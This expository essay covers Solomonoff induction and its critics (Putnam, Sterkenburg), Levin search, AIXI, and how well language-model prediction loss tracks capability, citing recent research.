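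When we estimate M(x) by running U on possible inputs, we cannot always tell when to stop. Suppose that of the 32 possible inputs of five bits, two have made U print x, 18 have made it print something incompatible with x, and 12 have done neither. M(x) is then between 2/32 and 14/32. Some of the 12 may eventually make U print x, perhaps after it reads more bits, and others may have put U in an endless loop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell in every case whether a computation will ever stop (the halting problem), and the same is true of whether it will ever print x. With more time, the lower limit rises to M(x), but the upper limit stays too high because it still includes the inputs that leave U stuck for ever.

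The missing probability also matters for computability. If M(x0) and M(x1) had to add up to a known total of, say, 0.5, then a lower bound of 0.2 for one would give an upper bound of 0.3 for the other. A program could then calculate both to any accuracy by narrowing the bounds. Normalisation makes the probabilities add up, but no program can then approach them from below. Hutter doesn't count this as a loss, since predictions are ratios, which no program can approach from below anyway.

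A ratio can move in either direction as the search goes on. If the search has found one 5-bit code for x0 and none for x1, the estimated probability of a 0 is 1. When a slow 4-bit code for x1 turns up, the estimate drops to 1/3. Another code for x0 could push it up again. The estimates converge to the right value, but no program can guarantee at any stage that the latest estimate is better than the one before.

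### Putnam's diagonal argument

The halting problem rules out the obvious method of calculating M. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap shows that every other method must fail too. Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took Carnap to be seeking an "optimum" or "universal" learning machine. Putnam required such a machine to eventually detect every computable pattern and to make predictions that a program can calculate. He proved that no predictor can meet both conditions.

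For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence that it fails to predict. We first compute the probability it assigns to the first symbol being 1. If that probability is less than 0.5, we make the first symbol 1, and otherwise we make it 0. We then give the predictor that symbol as input, choose the second symbol by the same rule, and continue forever. The predictor assigns each symbol a probability of 0.5 or less, so it never converges on the sequence. Yet the sequence has a definite pattern, because a program can print it by running the predictor and applying the rule.

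When applied to Laplace's rule of succession, the construction produces the sequence 0101 and so on, the alternation that Carnap's predictor could not learn. The rule first gives a 1 the probability 1/2, so the first symbol is 0. It then gives a 1 the probability 1/3, so the second symbol is 1. The next two probabilities are 1/2 and 2/5, so the next two symbols are 0 and 1. Someone could add a test for alternation to the predictor, but the new predictor would also be computable, so the construction would produce another sequence that defeats it.

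On a sequence built to defeat it, a computable predictor has a squared error of at least 0.25 at every step, so its total error grows without limit. If the predictor's program has 1,000 bits, a program for the sequence needs only a few more, so M's total squared error on that sequence stays below about 350. The computable predictor's total passes 350 by about the 1,400th symbol. One could define a sequence that defeats M in the same way, but no program could print it.

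### Completeness and approximation

Solomonoff called a predictor complete if it finds any describable regularity, given enough data. He answered critics of incomputability with Putnam's result that every computable predictor misses some describable regularity, so "incomputability is the only way we can achieve completeness". He also thought incomputability did no practical harm, because people can use approximations. He compared M with the square root of 2, which no fraction equals exactly, but conceded that a program can calculate how far a fraction is from the square root of 2, while no program can give a useful limit on the error of an approximation to M.

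For this reason he preferred to compare approximating M to the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. With many cities, nobody can check all the routes, but anyone can measure two and keep the shorter one without knowing how far it is from the best. Solomonoff held that one can likewise always tell which of two approximations to M is better and by how much. To estimate future errors, he recommended testing a predictor on held-back data, as statisticians do with other methods.

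The comparison with the travelling salesman works for M(x) itself, because all the running totals lie below M(x) and so the largest is the closest. It doesn't carry over to predictions, because a total closer to M(x) can come with a worse estimate of the next symbol. A shorter route is also useful in itself, whereas a higher total is useful only if it improves the predictions.

Sterkenburg has a more basic objection. Anyone who uses an approximation must decide at each step when to stop calculating and predict. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If no program can make the decision, nobody can carry out the procedure in practice. Any usable approximation therefore loses the completeness that was M's main advantage.

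Sterkenburg also argues that Levin's framework does not escape Putnam's argument, even in theory. A mixture of all computable predictors would be universal for that class but would not belong to it, because Putnam's construction rules out a computable predictor that matches all the others. Levin tried to avoid this problem by including machines that may never give an answer. A program can list all of these machines, since it need not check which ones always answer. The resulting class of semimeasures contains M, which dominates every other member, so M seems to be universal for a class to which it belongs.

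A program can approach M from below, but no program can approach M's predictions from below, as Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015. Sterkenburg's shorter proof is another diagonal argument. Suppose a program could approach the predictions from below. A second program could then print 1s until the first program's estimate for another 1 passes 0.5, which must happen eventually because an endless string of 1s is computable. It would then print a 0 and repeat the process for ever. The resulting sequence is computable, but M would give less than 0.5 to each of its infinitely many 0s, which contradicts the convergence theorem. Letting predictors consult answers to the halting problem doesn't help, because the construction can then use the same answers.

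Gács and Vitányi accept as "justified" the criticism that M is incomputable while the sources it predicts are computable. They answer that a predictor should not have to belong to the same class as its sources. Research on more limited classes has also found that a predictor that succeeds on every source in a class typically lies outside it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) give probably the best defence in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, where they say that Solomonoff arguably solved the problem of formalising induction. They compare his prior to the axioms of set theory, in which mathematicians can formulate all of mathematics. No program can decide which statements follow from those axioms, but few mathematicians would call the axioms a failure for that reason.

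I think this defence works for M as a definition of ideal prediction.

It does not rescue the idea of a usable universal method. Sterkenburg adds that without the computability requirement, a plain mixture of all computable sources would do just as well. Solomonoff proposed such a mixture in 1964, and its probabilities add up to one without correction. M still has the advantage that a simple procedure can approximate it from below.

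Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma that Sven Neth posed in 2023. Defenders answer the objection that M is incomputable by pointing to approximations, and worries about the choice of machine by pointing out that different versions of M agree in the long run. But two computable approximations may never agree, so defenders cannot use both answers at once.

### Does the theorem justify Occam's razor?

M gives more weight to sources with short programs, and it provably predicts well. Rathmanner and Hutter claim that the universal prior reflects both Occam's razor and Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that agrees with the observations. This is a weaker claim than saying that the theorem justifies Occam's razor.

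Sterkenburg denies that the proof depends on simplicity, since it needs only Levin's inequality. If a mixture gives a source a positive weight w, its expected total squared error on data from that source is at most half of ln(1/w). With the usual weights, this bound is about 6.9 for a source of 20 bits and 34.7 for one of 100 bits. Swapping the two weights would swap the two bounds, and the predictor would still converge on both sources.

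Even the link between M and short codes depends on how one describes M. If U reads tosses of a coin that lands heads two times in three, then among codes of the same length, those with more heads are more likely. Yet Sterkenburg, in earlier work, and Wood and colleagues showed that the full set of universal machines yields the same set of distributions with this coin as with a fair one.

A partial reply is that the weights in a mixture can't add up to more than 1, so only a finite number of sources can have a weight above any given level. Almost all sources with long programs must then have very small weights, whatever anyone prefers. But people can still favour any finite set of complicated sources. Sterkenburg also points out that every predictor favours strings with short encodings in some code, because any set of probabilities corresponds to a set of code lengths. A preference for simplicity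 therefore means little until someone chooses the language, which brings back the problem of the reference machine.

Agreement with intuitions about induction mattered less to Solomonoff than to some of his defenders. In 1997 he called it "a peripheral issue" and wrote that the main question about these methods was "Do they work?" The 1978 theorem shows that M does work on computable sources, with or without Occam's razor. It does not cover computable approximations, so people have to test their accuracy on actual problems.

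## From prediction to a general problem solver, 1967 to 2026

By 1967 Solomonoff regarded his models of induction as effectively equivalent, but a good predictor cannot by itself prove theorems or design rockets. He connected prediction to problem solving in a 1986 paper, *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, and again in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, published in 2010, after his death. He argued that solving a problem means searching among candidate solutions. Predicting which candidates will work shortens the search, and each solution improves the next prediction.

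### Problems as searches

In 1986 Solomonoff divided almost all the problems of science and mathematics into two classes. One class is inversion problems, in which we have a program M and a string c, and we want an x such that M(x) = c. Solving x + sin x = 3 is one example. To integrate an expression, we can let M be a program that differentiates and look for a string that M turns into the expression. To prove a theorem, we can let M be a program that checks proofs and look for a proof that passes. McCarthy had described problems this way at Dartmouth, and Solomonoff had objected that predicting a sequence did not fit.

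Prediction fits the second class, time-limited optimisation. Here M gives each string a score, and the task is to find a string with the highest possible score before time runs out. Examples include designing the cheapest rocket that meets a specification, with a five-year limit, and finding the physical laws that best explain some data. Nobody can know that a theory is the best possible, only that it is the best so far, so without a time limit the task would have no definite end.

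In both classes, a program can test the candidates, and the test is given in advance. Solomonoff thought algorithmic probability supplied a good test for scientific theories, but people would have to find their own tests for many other tasks.

### Levin search

Solomonoff used the example of a gambling house to explain the best order of search. Every bet has the same prize, but the bets differ in cost and in probability of winning. To spend as little as possible before winning, a gambler should start with the bet that gives the most probability per dollar. Suppose one bet costs $1 and wins one time in ten, while another costs $10 and wins half the time. Starting with the $1 bet costs an average of $10, which is $1 plus a 90 percent chance of paying another $10, compared with $10.50 for starting with the $10 bet.

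We rarely know in advance the time t it takes to generate and test a candidate solution, and some candidates run forever. In 1973, Levin published a search method, now called Levin search, that works without knowing t. It starts with a small time limit T and gives each candidate a running time of p × T, where p is the probability that the candidate is a solution. A program stuck in an endless loop therefore uses only its own share of the time. If no candidate succeeds, T doubles and the search starts again.

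A solution gets enough time once T reaches t/p. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so each round takes at most T, and all the earlier rounds together take less than the final T. The total time is therefore roughly proportional to t/p. Solomonoff put the maximum at 2t/p, although the total can approach 4t/p if the last doubling takes T to nearly 2t/p.

At one microsecond per test, a solution with a probability of 2^-40 has a t/p of about 12.7 days. If better prediction raises the probability to 2^-20, which is equivalent to compressing the solution's code from 40 bits to 20, t/p falls to about one second. Solomonoff guessed that good compressors could shorten code by a factor of two or perhaps three, once the machine had solved enough problems to learn from.

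The same arithmetic also limits the method. If the length of a 1,000-bit solution is halved to 500 bits, the search would still take 2^500 microseconds, far longer than the age of the universe. The machine can find such a solution only if it has already learned large building blocks that a short code can combine to form it.

Levin had proved that his search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest method, but the constant can be enormous. Solomonoff reduced it to 2 by assuming that the probabilities already contain everything known about the problem. He warned that this did not solve most of artificial intelligence, since someone still has to put that knowledge into the probabilities.

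His argument is also narrower than the later slogan that intelligence is prediction. In his design, prediction only guides the search, and the machine must still run and test the candidates.

### The machine he planned

One of Solomonoff's examples from 1986 shows how the machine would learn. It has to discover the meaning of arithmetical signs from lines such as "35, 41, + : 76" and "8, 9, × : 72". It writes programs with seven symbols. R1, R2 and R3 stand for the three items before the colon, and the other four symbols stand for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The program for the first line is R1, R2, Add. If all the symbols are equally likely, its probability is 1/7 × 1/7 × 1/7, or 1/343. After enough examples, the machine finds that programs nearly always begin with R1, R2, and that the sign in the problem predicts the last symbol. The right program then has a probability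 close to 1.

After solving a problem, the machine updates its probabilities by compression. It looks for a single code for its old data and the new solution that is shorter than separate codes for the two. Solomonoff compared this to Kepler's laws, which summarised Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets and made Newton's laws easier to find. The search for a shorter code is itself a time-limited optimisation problem, so a machine that got better at such problems could also get better at learning. At first, a human operator would help with the compression.

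The approach depends on whether probabilities can express what a good problem solver knows. Solomonoff gave examples where they can, but did not try to prove that they always can. A planning module could estimate the probability that the quickest way to solve a problem is to split it into parts, restate it, or pass it to a routine for algebra or integration. An analogy question in an intelligence test can be answered by comparing code lengths. If one answer allows the whole set of figures to be described in 100, 103, 103 or 105 bits, and another in 105, 107 or 108, the summed probabilities make the first answer about 30 times as likely.

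The training sequence had to keep each new problem within reach. If the trainer knows a problem's solution, t/p, which Solomonoff called the conceptual jump size, gives a rough upper limit on the search time. The trainer can start with simple functions and combine them into harder ones, or break the solution of a hard problem into simpler functions, invent a problem for each, and present these problems in reverse order. Solomonoff expected that the machine would eventually become too complicated for the trainer to calculate the jump sizes. The trainer would then have to treat it like a human student, judging what it had learned by which problems it solved easily.

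### What ran on a computer

Most of this remained a design. In 1986 Solomonoff wrote that "very little has been programmed". The only program written specifically for the system compressed text by introducing new symbols for recurring sequences. In the 2010 paper, he said he had worked mainly on elementary algebra, beginning with evaluating expressions and solving simple equations. He planned to move on to calculus and then to English sentences about algebra.

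He nevertheless called his techniques for designing training sequences, updating the probabilities and measuring learning "adequate for designing a true AGI" (artificial general intelligence). If the machine failed to learn, he said, the fault would lie in the training sequence or the updating method. This makes the claim hard to test, because any failure can be blamed on too large a step in the training sequence.

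Jürgen Schmidhuber tested a related idea in 2002 with his Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS. It searches for programs using Levin's method and can reuse programs that solved earlier problems. According to Solomonoff, it guided its search by applying Laplace's rule to the instructions in earlier solutions. Schmidhuber first trained OOPS to print some number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s. It then learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Its program worked for any number of discs up to 30, and the shortest solution for 30 discs has more than a billion moves.

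The experiment showed that a short program found by search can solve a problem with a very long answer, and that experience with one task can help with another. But both tasks have simple recursive solutions, and Schmidhuber chose their order, so the experiment is much weaker evidence that a long training sequence could lead from arithmetic to science.

### Adding goals and actions

A predictor has no goals and does not act. One trained on the games of poor chess players will predict poor moves, however accurate it becomes. In Solomonoff's design, a person supplies the goal by setting a problem with a test of success. An agent in a changing environment also has to act before it has all the relevant information, and its actions affect what it observes next.

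Hutter proposed an ideal agent of this kind, called AIXI, in 2000. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a combination of Solomonoff induction and sequential decision theory. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every program that could be producing the observations and rewards in response to its actions. It discards the programs that are inconsistent with its experience so far and gives each remaining program q a weight of 2^-|q|. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some future time, assuming that it will keep choosing in the same way.

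Suppose that only two programs remain and the agent has one action left. A 10-bit program predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and a 12-bit program predicts 0 for left and 10 for right. Their normalised weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The expected reward is 0.8 for going left and 2 for going right, so AIXI goes right, even though the likelier program predicts no reward for doing so.

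Like M, AIXI is incomputable, but it depends far more on the reference machine. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so a bad prior can cause only a limited amount of error on a computable source, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter used this difference to construct universal machines with which AIXI goes permanently wrong. For any computable policy, such as always turning left, they can choose a machine that gives most of the weight to worlds where any departure from the policy means zero reward from then on. As long as AIXI expects some reward from turning left, it never turns right, so it never learns that turning right is harmless.

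This weakens Solomonoff's answer to the problem of the reference machine. He could say that enough data would make up for a poor choice of machine in prediction, but a poor choice can prevent an agent from ever collecting that data.

### Neural networks as approximations

Language models are neural networks that give probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the network to lower its log loss on a large body of text. M also does well on log loss.

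In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on the output of a universal machine instead of human text. They limited the length and running time of the programs, so the data came from a computable version of M. A network that reached the lowest possible log loss on unlimited data of this kind would make the same predictions as that version, and raising the limits would bring it closer to M. The proof assumes that the network can represent those predictions and that training finds them, assumptions they call unrealistic.

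In the experiments, larger networks predicted better. Large Transformers, the type of network used in current language models, also transferred what they had learned from the machine's output to other tasks. The most direct comparison with an ideal predictor used a simpler source, Markov chains with variable-length memory, because a program can calculate the best predictions for them. On 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, the largest Transformer matched the optimal predictor. This shows that a network can learn to average over many hypotheses as Bayes' rule requires, at least for a class of hypotheses much smaller than all programs.

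Later work has used different training data. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) starts with random data and gives them structure by passing them through random computations, before anyone has chosen a task. Training on the resulting data improved later learning. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a generator that searches for useful programs in a small universal language in which every string of instructions runs.

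Researchers disagree about whether models trained on human text also approximate M. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they do, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues the opposite. The second paper compares a search over short programs with several statistical predictors and a small Transformer on 48 sequences of 128 bits, each produced by a simple rule. The Transformer is explicitly not meant to represent a leading language model, so the test provides little evidence about large systems.

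Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study the prediction error of a network that only approximates the ideal. If the network's expected log loss is η bits above that of the ideal mixture of sources, its extra squared error, averaged over sources according to their prior weights, is at most a constant times η. For a single source of weight w, however, the extra error can be of the order of η/w, which is very large for sources with long descriptions because their weights are so small.

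Li and Teng's proof shows how a network can have a low expected log loss and still predict rare sequences badly. If the opening of a sequence has a probability of 2^-20 under the ideal mixture, a network could replace its next 10,000 predictions with coin tosses and its expected log loss would rise by less than 0.01 bits, because the opening almost never occurs. They think this helps explain why models can do well on benchmarks overall but badly on rare tasks, and they see it as an argument for extra training data on the rare tasks that matter.

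Sterkenburg doubts that M is a useful guide. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and limits on program length and running time that make the predictor count as an approximation to M. Calling a network an approximation is therefore uninformative until someone fixes the machine, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one machine to another. He thinks that, as practical advice, "approximate M" means little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

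Sterkenburg applies this to the finding by Mingard and colleagues that networks with random parameters tend to compute simple functions. They measured simplicity with a standard compression algorithm as a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg considers the result interesting but sees no reason to treat this bias as a version of the universal prior. He prefers to ask which kinds of data it suits and where it fails. Li and Teng's theorem partly addresses his concern, since it gives a precise measure of the distance from an ideal once the prior is fixed. But for a model trained on human text, the relevant prior is the mix of sources in that text, and that mix need not resemble a prior based on program length.

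### Prediction error and ability

Whatever their relation to M, language models allow a direct test of whether better prediction brings greater ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. (The equivalence has a condition. Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved it for compressors that preserve the order of their inputs, and showed that if certain cryptographic functions exist, it fails without that restriction.)

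Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity is the average log loss per token, using natural logarithms instead of base 2 (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Between those scores, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 40 to 47 percent.

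Solomonoff's formula shows why this seemingly small gain could matter. If the same improvement applied to every token of a 1,000-token program, the program's probability would rise by a factor of e^150, or about 10^65, and t/p would fall by the same factor. Progress has also sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

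Prediction error is still an incomplete measure of ability. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. In oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same log-perplexity, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capabilities index that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 predicts better than either, at 0.876, but scores 137, lower than o1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

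Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of this effect from 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal log-perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Models therefore improved about half as fast when their text prediction did not improve, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models.

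These results count against the slogan that intelligence is prediction more than against Solomonoff's argument. The p in his formula is the probability of a solution given a problem, and a model can improve at predicting solutions without getting better at predicting ordinary text. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers resembles his planned machine, which would generate candidates, test them and make successful methods more likely. But developers adjust a network's parameters, whereas his machine would search for a shorter code for all the solutions so far.

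Reinforcement learning also shapes what a model does with its abilities. Kaplan says this stage teaches models, among other things, to be helpful, honest and harmless. To act in the world, a model needs what Raschka calls a harness, the surrounding software that lets it apply its knowledge.
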